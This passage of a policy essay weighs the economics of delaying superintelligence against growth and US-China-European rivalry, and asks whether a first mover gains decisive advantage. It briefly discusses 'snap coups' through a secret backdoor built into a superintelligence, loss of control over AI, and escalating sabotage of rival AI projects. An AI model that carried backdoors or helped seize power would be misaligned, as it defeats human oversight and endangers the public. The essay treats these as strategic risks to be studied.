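A society can also spend money to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, again values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spending 5% of GDP each year to prevent it could be justified, provided the spending works. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile even if people placed no value on future generations.

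For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, quotes him as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

These sums weaken the growth argument, which relies on a choice between growth and safety. A country whose income grows by an extra 2% a year could spend half of one year's gain on safety research and still grow faster than before. But money cannot entirely replace time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones and new researchers need training.

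### Who takes the gamble?

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a five-year delay is 0.0005% of that time, so future generations would gain from the delay even if it reduced the risk by a tiny amount. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if we count future people, but his 2026 paper deliberately counts only people who are already alive.

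In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite incomes but no better health, that risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and approaches zero as distant generations come to count fully. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But that result compares AI now with no AI ever. Later generations would get the same long lives if AI arrived ten years late, so they would gain almost nothing from building it sooner.

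In his calculations, Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover or remember. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his figures allow.

People alive today also have different interests. With γ at 2 and the same tenfold rise in income, someone who consumes half the average should accept a risk of up to 26%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only up to 6%. Bostrom similarly finds that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. He thinks this strengthens the case for speed if society gives priority to the worst off.

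People may not want what is good for them according to such a model. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children favours waiting, but people also have parents, who may not live to see a later launch. At 58, Häggström has a personal stake in faster medical progress, yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

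Nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. A few companies now make the decisions that affect this risk, and their leaders would receive an unusually large share of the profit and fame. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent might be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival would accept a higher risk. Governments also impose risks on people without asking each of them, for instance by licensing nuclear power stations, but they do so under laws that voters can change. A nuclear accident also would not kill the whole population of countries that had no vote.

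### Never, or a few years later?

Most of these calculations, including the 13% and 97% limits, compare building AI with never having it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, want a global ban with no fixed end, so it is fair to count everything people would lose without superintelligence against their proposal. But people who make the growth argument often count the same losses against proposals such as Amodei's, which would delay the most capable systems by a year or two.

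The case for a short delay can be strong even for someone who would accept a good deal of risk. Take a person with a γ of 2 who expects to live another 50 years, and suppose AI would multiply incomes by ten with a 5% risk of extinction. Since 5% is well below 13%, that person should prefer AI now to no AI at all. Launching now is worth

0.95 × 6.9 × 50 ≈ 328

while waiting five years, if the risk falls to p in the meantime, is worth

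5 × 6 + (1 − p) × 6.9 × 45

Waiting is better if p is below 4.1%. The same person should therefore prefer a five-year delay if it lowers the risk by even one percentage point.

The delay has to reduce the risk by more if AI would also save lives. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths from disease and ageing on the day it arrived. A five-year delay would then lead to about 310 million deaths that AI would have prevented, equal to just under 4% of the people now alive. To make up for that, the delay would have to cut a risk of 20% to about 17%, or a risk of 5% to little more than 1%. The actual number of deaths would be smaller, because new treatments need trials and take years to reach most patients, but it would still be far too large to ignore.

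Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further, and that his calculations apply only after that. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. An error in his code had kept it from finding the best pause. After he corrected the error in August 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile.

How long to wait depends above all on what safety researchers can achieve during the delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI and AI that surpasses the best human scientists. In the model, lengthening this period from 18 to 69 months cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The steep fall is largely due to another assumption,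 that each year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the remaining danger. If the research achieved nothing, a delay could increase the danger, because people would spend longer living with systems they could not control.

Bostrom's model is just as sensitive to its assumptions. He recommends waiting almost four years if the risk starts at 50% and safety work halves it each year, but launching at once if safety work lowers the risk by only 1% a year. Anyone who uses the growth argument against a short delay therefore has to show that safety researchers would make little progress in the extra time, which can't be shown by forecasting economic growth.

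## How do slow growth and rivalry reinforce each other?

A country that waits a year or two for more powerful AI will still get most of the growth that AI can bring. But a government that compares its country with a rival sees the wait as more dangerous, and slow growth as a security problem as well as an economic one, because a country's power depends partly on how much it produces relative to others.

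### Why relative growth matters

Armies, foreign aid and subsidies for industry all come out of national output. The historian Paul Kennedy argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that uneven economic growth had repeatedly shifted the military balance between states over five centuries. Even a modest difference in growth adds up if it lasts. If two economies start out equal, then after t years

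larger economy ÷ smaller economy = ((1 + faster growth rate) ÷ (1 + slower growth rate))^t

Suppose each produces $10 trillion a year, and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 5%. After 20 years they produce $14.9 trillion and $26.5 trillion, so the ratio is

(1.05 ÷ 1.02)^20 ≈ 1.8

If both countries spend 3% of their output on defence, their budgets start at $300 billion each and end at about $450 billion for the slower country and $800 billion for the faster one. Although the slower country's output has grown by about half, it would have to spend 5.4% of that output to keep up.

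The United States and China have recently reported growth rates close to these, with the United States growing more slowly, though their economies did not start out equal. China's economy is roughly two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but larger after adjusting for lower Chinese prices.

Output is only a rough guide to power. When the First Opium War began in 1839, China's economy was several times larger than Britain's, but Britain had steam-powered gunboats and better artillery, and it won.

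Combining the two arguments makes each harder to answer. A short delay reduces growth only slightly, but it may matter more if a rival uses it to get ahead. If the rival agreed to slow down too, that would satisfy someone who worries only about the rival, but people who also want growth could still object.

The two arguments fit together less well when another country succeeds. If a laboratory in Shanghai finds a cure for Alzheimer's, someone who wants growth will welcome it, since Americans can take the drug too, but someone who cares only about relative power may regret that China will earn the profits. The growth argument depends on new ideas spreading widely, but a country can gain a lasting economic lead from AI only if its rivals are slow to copy it.

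### Will there be a second Great Divergence?

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers linked growth and rivalry most fully in its January 2026 report on AI and the "Great Divergence", historians' name for the period when the first countries to industrialise pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council notes that most economies had grown at a similarly slow rate for centuries before then. It asks whether AI will cause another divergence, after 25 years in which many developing countries grew faster than rich ones.

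Most of its evidence concerns who leads in AI. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies. The United States also had about 74% of the AI computing capacity in a 2025 dataset that covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. The Council ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third.

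The comparison of private investment overstates America's lead over China, because the Chinese state does much of the country's AI spending. The Council itself cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI in 2025.

A lead in AI also does not have to become a lead in growth. The Council cites a Microsoft report which found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was just 11 months behind the United States. Suppose AI raises American growth from 2% to 5% a year, and a rival gets the same boost 11 months later. The American economy would gain less than 3% on its rival:

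(1.05 ÷ 1.02)^(11/12) ≈ 1.03

The gap would then stop widening. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the same 11-month lead would be worth about 25%. A short lead therefore matters much more to people who expect explosive growth. In practice, a rival might take much longer to put AI to use than to build a good model.

Most of the GDP forecasts the Council collects describe a one-time gain. If AI makes a country 7% richer and growth then returns to its old rate, the country stays 7% richer than it would have been. The original Great Divergence grew so large because industrial countries kept growing faster for more than a century. Robin Hanson's forecast describes a lasting rise in growth, but it assumes machines that can do every job, and the Council mostly leaves such AI out of its analysis.

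The history of industrialisation also gives little reason to fear a short delay. An economy that grows one percentage point faster than another for a century ends up 2.7 times as large. If the faster growth starts two years late, the figure is 2.65. The economist Tara Sinclair, quoted in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution*, expects AI to take 20 or 30 years to become transformative, because people have to create new businesses to make use of it.

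People in many countries already use AI, which makes a divergence between the leading powers less likely. Americans account for only 19% of ChatGPT traffic, according to the Council, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity. If AI divides the world, the countries left behind may be mostly poor ones, as in the nineteenth century. That would be a serious problem, but not a reason for the United States to hurry ahead of China.

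In its one direct comparison of growth rates, the Council reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of large rich economies. But the partnership began only in December 2025, so it cannot have caused the earlier growth. It also includes the United Arab Emirates, whose economy was already growing quickly.

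### Vance's speech and the American plan

Vice President JD Vance had already combined the two arguments in a February 2025 speech, transcribed as *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that this new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators. He also promised to keep the United States in the lead and to stop hostile countries from acquiring dangerous AI.

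Vance used both arguments against safety rules. He said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power stations and chip factories. He added that large companies often ask for safety regulation because it protects them from smaller competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show whether the danger is real.

Five months later, the administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the title "Winning the Race". In it, the administration wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time. The president's science, AI and national security advisers all signed the introduction.

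In the plan, the White House wants America to have the world's most powerful AI systems and to adopt AI faster, two aims that call for different policies. It writes that the main bottleneck today is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations. It blames distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and, in fields such as health care, a lack of clear standards for managing risk. To speed up adoption, it proposes places where companies can test AI under relaxed rules, and studies of how much AI raises productivity in realistic tasks. It also wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to compare their use of AI with their rivals', which makes adoption a security goal as well as an economic one.

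Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments and companies use the race as a general case against oversight, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters, he writes, assume that a lead in AI will last, that regulation slows innovation considerably, and that moving faster helps national security more than weaker safeguards harm it. His account fits Vance's speech better than it fits the whole plan, which also calls for research on controlling AI systems and for testing the most capable models for security risks.

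### China: more output from fewer workers

China's economy still grows faster than America's, but it is slowing down. Official figures in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Highlights of 2026 Government Work Report* (2026) show that it grew by an average of 5.4% a year between 2021 and 2025, and by 5% in 2025. The national government's growth target for 2026 is 4.5% to 5%, the lowest since 1991, according to Michigan Public's *China sets a lower economic growth target of 4.5% to 5%* (2026). A slump in the property market is one reason.

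The population is also ageing. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reports that the number of Chinese people aged 16 to 59 fell by 6.6 million in 2025, to 851 million, while the number over 60 rose by 13 million, to 323 million. The working-age population therefore shrank by about 0.8% in a single year. For the economy to grow by 4.5% at that rate of decline, output per person of working age has to rise by

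1.045 ÷ 0.992 − 1 ≈ 5.3%

The government hopes AI will provide some of this increase. In August 2025 China's State Council (2025) issued guidance for its "AI Plus" programme, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The Council wants AI agents to fill jobs where workers are scarce, and AI to help care for old people and children. It expects the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030.

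The programme's best-known targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These figures are less precise than they look, because the State Council counts phones, computers, cars and wearable gadgets with AI as smart devices. Manufacturers could do much to reach the target just by selling new phones, whether or not factories and hospitals became more productive. A later plan for manufacturing has a narrower goal, to select 1,000 companies as models for others, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*.

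Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI than about building artificial general intelligence. In his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he says they are competing to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and put AI into physical products such as robots and cars. Some Chinese companies do talk about building general intelligence, and outsiders disagree about how seriously the country is pursuing it.

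China emphasizes applying AI partly by choice and partly out of necessity. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies have much less money to spend. Chan reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If chips became plentiful, China might put more effort into frontier models. The State Council already supports research on new models and very large computing clusters.

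Rivalry with the United States has influenced China's chip policy most of all. According to Chan, American restrictions persuaded Chinese leaders to seek self-sufficiency throughout the supply chain, and domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had at least 90% of that market. For Beijing, falling behind in AI therefore means both growing too slowly to support an ageing population and depending on technology that Washington can cut off.

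Some Western writers think China has chosen the better strategy. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that power will come from using AI throughout the economy, and they point out that China has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. But China's growth slowed during the years when its factories installed most of those robots. Wide use of a technology does not guarantee fast growth, though China's growth might have slowed even more without the robots.

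### Europe: the fear of dependence

The best-known argument for a European response came from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, in a report for the European Commission in September 2024. He calculated that the gap between American and EU output had widened from a little over 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. After adjusting for price differences, the 2023 gap was 12%. He found that most of the gap in output per person came from lower productivity. Outside the technology sector, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity for 20 years.

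Draghi warned that without faster productivity growth, Europe could not pay for its welfare states, protect the climate and remain independent all at once. Like the American plan, his report treats growth as necessary for power, but by power he mostly means Europe's ability to make its own decisions. He wanted European companies to use AI widely in industries where they were already strong, such as car manufacturing and pharmaceuticals.

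The Council of Economic Advisers makes Europe's decline look steeper by measuring the EU's output as a share of the world's. That share fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. Growing only about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the world is enough to halve an economy's share over 45 years. Much of the fall came from rapid growth in Asia, which did not make Europeans poorer.

European governments want more computing capacity of their own as well as wider use of AI. French organisers hoped the Paris summit would attract investment and make Europe a credible competitor to the United States and China, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). The EU also plans to support "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running AI. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European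 Commission, said Europe planned seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. That is roughly a twentieth of the $650 billion the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so the gigafactories may make Europe less dependent but are unlikely to put it in the lead.

In July 2026 the EU also postponed part of the AI Act, its main law on AI. The delay covers duties for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The deadline for companies to comply moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

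The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package meant to simplify digital rules, cut companies' costs and help them compete. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and some governments had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules.

Before the proposal, executives of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and Draghi called in September for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. It is hard to know whether the EU would have delayed the rules without that pressure, but the missing standards would have made the original date difficult to keep anyway.

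The delay mainly helps companies that want to use AI in sensitive work. It does little to help anyone build a more powerful model, because the Act covers developers of general-purpose models under separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025.

Britain shares Europe's fear of dependence. In January 2025 its government adopted a plan to make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker", a goal that applies as much to reliance on friendly American companies as to competition with China. The plan followed more than 15 years of weak productivity growth. The government cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year.

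### Wider use or more powerful models?

These governments use similar language about competition but worry about different losses.

| Government | What it means by falling behind | Policies that address the fear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A rival has better AI, sets the standards and gains a military advantage | More powerful models, chip controls, exports of American AI |
| China | Growth is too slow for an ageing country, and foreigners control vital technology | Wide use of AI, domestic chips |
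| European Union | Incomes lag and Europe depends on foreign companies | Wide use of AI, European computing capacity |
| Britain | The country buys AI from abroad and gains little from making it | Wide use of AI, support for domestic AI companies |

Governments that mainly want growth from cheaper work have more reason to spread AI than to build the best model. Suppose one country has the best AI in the world, which cuts costs by 30% wherever firms use it, but firms use it for only a tenth of their work. Total costs fall by

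0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

Another country has slightly weaker AI that cuts costs by only 25% where it is used, but its firms use it for 40% of their work, so their overall costs fall by 10%. The first country could overtake the second by training workers and helping small firms adopt AI, without improving its models.

More powerful models matter most when a small group can achieve a lot with them. A company whose model designs better models can speed up AI research even if nobody else in the country uses AI. An intelligence agency needs only one very capable model to find weaknesses in a rival's computers. Governments that count on automated research or military advantage therefore have stronger reasons to push for better frontier models.

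A policy that serves one goal can damage the other. American companies increasingly use Chinese models that anyone can download and adapt. Chan reports that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models made by Alibaba, because it is fast, capable and cheap. That helps Airbnb's productivity and therefore American growth. But someone worried about China's influence might want to ban the model, even if a replacement would cost Airbnb more.

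Safety rules also affect the two goals differently. Testing a new frontier model for several months delays its release, but the same tests may persuade a hospital that the model is safe to use. Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They argue that independent testing would help Western countries catch up in using AI. People may trust a technology for reasons that have little to do with its safety, such as state propaganda, but the White House also names distrust and unclear risk standards as causes of slow adoption.

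Slow adoption is a weak reason to develop frontier models faster, since companies could use a delay to learn how to work with the models they already have. Better agents might speed up adoption at an insurance company whose work is already on computers, but they would not help a hospital that is waiting for rules on liability.

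## What would a state lose by coming second?

Supporters of the rivalry argument warn that a country that comes second in AI could face a stronger enemy, a growing economic gap, dependence on foreign technology and a world shaped by the winner's political values. The country could recover from most of these losses by catching up later, unless the winner could keep it from ever catching up. People disagree most about whether AI can give anyone that much power.

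### Military inferiority

The best-known military argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and Trammell's co-author on the model of growth and existential risk. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares the country that comes second to Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons and sensors.

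He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two and a half years would equal 25 years of ordinary progress, about the gap between the coalition and Iraq. He thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

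American officials have made similar claims. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, according to Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", including the defence budget. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* notes that he seemed to be answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, quotes a more concrete example from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In his example, a country that is six days ahead of its rival in getting a model that finds security holes has six days to repair its own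 systems or attack its rival's.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning such advantages into domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads. If an attack and missile defences together stopped 99% of them, six would still get through, enough to destroy several cities. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

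A country with a secure nuclear arsenal could still lose a great deal. It might have to back down in a dispute over Taiwan, or suffer a cyberattack that shut down its power stations. But those losses are much smaller than conquest, and weaker states have always faced similar ones.

### A growing economic gap

Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch wrote *AI Race* for the newsletter ChinaTalk soon after GPT-4's release in 2023. They warn that if China develops economically transformative AI first, the gap between its economy and America's could grow exponentially. They add that economic strength decides long wars. Germany and Japan had better weapons and tactics in the early years of the Second World War, but the Allies had more factories and people. American car plants could switch to making tanks and aircraft, and the United States eventually produced two thirds of the Allies' war supplies.

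A head start is worth the amount the economy grows during it, so a one-year lead is worth little at ordinary growth rates. If growth keeps accelerating, the same lead becomes worth more and more.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines the extreme case, in which the leader eventually produces more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. It concludes that this is possible, but only if the leader tries hard to achieve it. If the leader started with the same output as the rest of the world combined and had a one-year head start, its output would also have to grow 99-fold in a year, doubling about every eight weeks.

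A rival that catches up in AI models may still be behind in the economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a leader and a follower that compete in AI capabilities, in putting AI to use and in computing infrastructure. According to the author's summary, a cleverly designed Chinese model can close the gap in capabilities without closing the other two. A country's position in the economic contest therefore depends on far more than when its laboratories reach superintelligence.

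### Dependence on foreign technology

If a government depends on foreign AI, the supplier might raise its prices, censor some answers or cut off access during a dispute. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, warned a Senate subcommittee about such dependence in December 2025. In his written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he describes China's policy of "dual circulation" as an effort to stop relying on foreign supplies while making the rest of the world rely on Chinese ones. JD Vance used more dramatic language, warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

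Losing sovereignty over AI mostly threatens countries far behind the leaders. In *AI Sovereignty*, Timothy Clancy and Asmeret Naugle (2026) define sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, and note that it is enormously expensive. Britain or Brazil may have to depend on foreign AI. But a state that comes second by a few months has its own models, engineers and data centres, so the United States would not need Chinese AI just because it was slightly better.

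Dependence is also mutual. Victor Gao, of the Chinese think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, said that China's control of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, would help it prevent American dominance, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Many Chinese models are free to download, so a company that runs its own copy keeps it when relations with China deteriorate, although the company might stop getting improvements and might never find a weakness hidden in the model.

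### A world shaped by the winner's values

Chhabra also told the senators that the leading country in AI would shape the global order, so it mattered whether that country was democratic or authoritarian. Anthropic similarly argues that the political systems where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for using it. The company has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, but the mechanism is plausible. If schools and government offices around the world use models that avoid criticising the Chinese Communist Party, the Party gains influence without conquest. But that influence depends more on how widely the models are used than on whether the country that built them is first.

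Aschenbrenner gives the strongest reason to think a loss could be permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police officers, who could refuse orders or join a rebellion. A ruler with robot police, near-perfect lie detectors and AI that monitors every citizen might never lose power.

If the United States won, the Chinese government could still use AI to control its own population, unless the United States was prepared to overthrow it. The winner might also become a dictatorship. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence seizes power at home. An engineer could do this by building a secret backdoor into the system. Rushing to complete a project in secret would leave courts and legislators less time to guard against such a coup.

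### When is a lead decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote of "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Several things have to happen before being first gives a state this much power:

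1. **A sudden jump:** the leader's AI improves so fast that a small head start becomes an enormous difference in capability.
2. **A lead that rivals cannot copy:** they fail to steal the model, imitate it or discover the same methods for themselves.
3. **Conversion into power before rivals react:** the leader turns its better AI into weapons, production or control of other countries' computers while it is still ahead.

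Someone might give the jump a 50% chance, and each later step a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of a decisive advantage is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Even if each step has an 80% chance, the chance that all three happen is only about 51%. These numbers are illustrations, but a person must be very confident in every step to believe that whoever is first will rule the world.

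Turning an AI lead into power may be especially hard for the United States. Chhabra says China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's, and that China can build more than 200 times as many ships. If power comes from producing millions of drones, China might gain more from superintelligence even if it reached it some months after the United States. Being first matters more if power comes from hacking, which needs few factories.

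### A race without a finishing line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that an AI race has no finish line. The first country to land people on the Moon won the space race for good, but a country that builds the best AI this year has to compete again next year. They conclude that nobody can win permanently without conquering or disabling the other side.

Prasad and Welch agree that there is no finishing line, but they see this as a reason to compete harder. A country has to stay ahead the whole time because its rival might exploit any temporary weakness. If Chinese leaders thought they had drawn level and expected to fall behind again, they might attack Taiwan while they had the chance. Prasad and Welch call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia". But a growing American lead could also make war more likely, as one of their own examples suggests. Japan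 attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to become increasingly dependent on American supplies. Chinese leaders who expected to fall further behind every year would have a similar reason to act early.

Arbel and Tokson's stronger objection is that a leader often helps its rivals catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

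Some technological leads last for decades. American stealth aircraft and the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips stayed ahead that long because copying them takes specialised factories and skills that engineers learn by practice. AI depends on chips as well as ideas, so a lead in hardware is likely to last longer than one in methods. But Abiri points out that the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure as China and still had no durable lead in capabilities by 2025.

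The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that being second can be good enough. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and the American monopoly in between did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes him but adds that the order mattered greatly during the Second World War, when Nazi Germany might have built the bomb first, and less in the Cold War.

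Coming second may be worse with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a slightly weaker AI may be useless for defending computers against a stronger one. A modest nuclear arsenal can still deter a much larger one, since a few bombs on cities are enough.

### Ding's case for spreading technology

In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an essay adapted from his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's power depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through its economy, than on inventing the technology first. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which can improve work in nearly every industry, but only after a great many firms have learned to use them.

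Japan is Ding's most useful example. It did not overtake the United States, even though it led the world in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s and many Americans expected it to pull ahead. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, says he attributes this to American employers spreading computers more widely through their workforce and having more people with the skills to use them.

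Ding's history weakens the economic case for being first and strengthens the case for using AI widely. According to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him, he also thinks China is worse at spreading technology than most people assume. If he is right, China's emphasis on applying AI may be less of an advantage than it seems.

His examples may be a poor guide to superintelligence, though, since AI that can itself redesign a factory might spread much faster than electricity did. An army also does not have to wait for the rest of the economy before using a new weapon.

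### Could a small lead grow?

The best reply to these objections is that AI might improve AI. An AI that does AI research can help to build a better one, whereas a more advanced bomb does not help physicists to design the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working day and night, each doing research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

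Whether the lead grows depends on how much better AI speeds up further progress. A simple model is

rate of progress = r × C^k

where C is the capability of a country's AI, r is a constant and k measures how much better AI helps. Suppose the rival starts at 1, the leader at 1.1, and r is 1 per year. After 0.9 years, or almost eleven months, they have reached the following levels:

| How much better AI helps | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
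|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (k = 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 5% |
| In proportion to its capability (k = 1) | 2.7 | 2.5 | 10% |
| More than in proportion (k = 2) | 110 | 10 | 11-fold |

The rival is about five weeks behind in every row. When k is 2, however, five weeks is an enormous advantage. Soon afterwards the leader reaches a singularity, unless something outside the model, such as the supply of electricity, slows it down. If progress stopped at 110, the rival would get there about five weeks later, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into lasting power before then.

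Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI would keep speeding itself up this much. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and AI research needs chips and power stations as well as ideas. China could do well if electricity became the limit, since by Chhabra's figures it added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Forethought, however, estimated about a 50% chance that better AI software alone would keep accelerating progress.

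A leader that progresses very fast might also be harder to copy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argued that people leak secrets, spy and learn from competitors at an ordinary human pace, so if AI made progress 100 times faster, catching up in these ways would not become 100 times faster too. This is a good reason to doubt that rivals could catch up by reading papers and hiring researchers, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could catch up by theft. A spy who copies a finished model gets the result of all that research at once, and Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal their models.

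### Why a state close to dominance invites attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* also raises a different objection to racing. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They accept that superintelligence could be overwhelming, and compare its sole owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, so they do not expect rivals to wait for somebody to finish building it.

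If the United States were close to building superintelligence, China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of it and at their mercy if they kept control. Chinese leaders would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and American leaders would have the same reason if China were ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed.

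*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly aggressive measures a state could take against a rival's AI project. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Hackers or bribed employees could then secretly sabotage the training of a model, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. The state could next launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally fire missiles at data centres. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff.

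If this is right, the first premise of the rivalry argument undermines its conclusion. The more power a state would gain by coming first, the more its rivals would risk to stop it. The state that is behind also has options besides racing or surrendering.

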